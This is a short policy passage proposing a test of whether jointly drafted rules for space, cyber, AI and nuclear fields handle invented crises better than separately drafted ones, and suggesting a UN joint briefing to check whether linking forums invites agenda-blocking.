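Governments could test whether joint drafting produces better rules. Separate teams of space, cyber, AI and nuclear specialists would each write rules for their own field, while a mixed team wrote a single set for all four. Referees would then run several dozen invented crises twice, once under the specialists' combined rules and once under the mixed team's. If both sets of rules stopped about the same number of crises, there would be little reason to risk a joint negotiation. If the mixed team's rules stopped many more, governments should draft rules for all the fields together, even if they then took each rule to a separate forum for approval.

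An exercise cannot show whether governments would use a link between forums to block progress on one subject until they got what they wanted on another. The Secretary-General could test this easily by inviting the chairs of the space and cyber groups to a joint briefing on early warning, with no text to negotiate. His advisers could propose such a briefing in their full recommendations, due in June 2027. If a government responded by blocking the agenda of either group, the case for keeping the groups separate would be much stronger.
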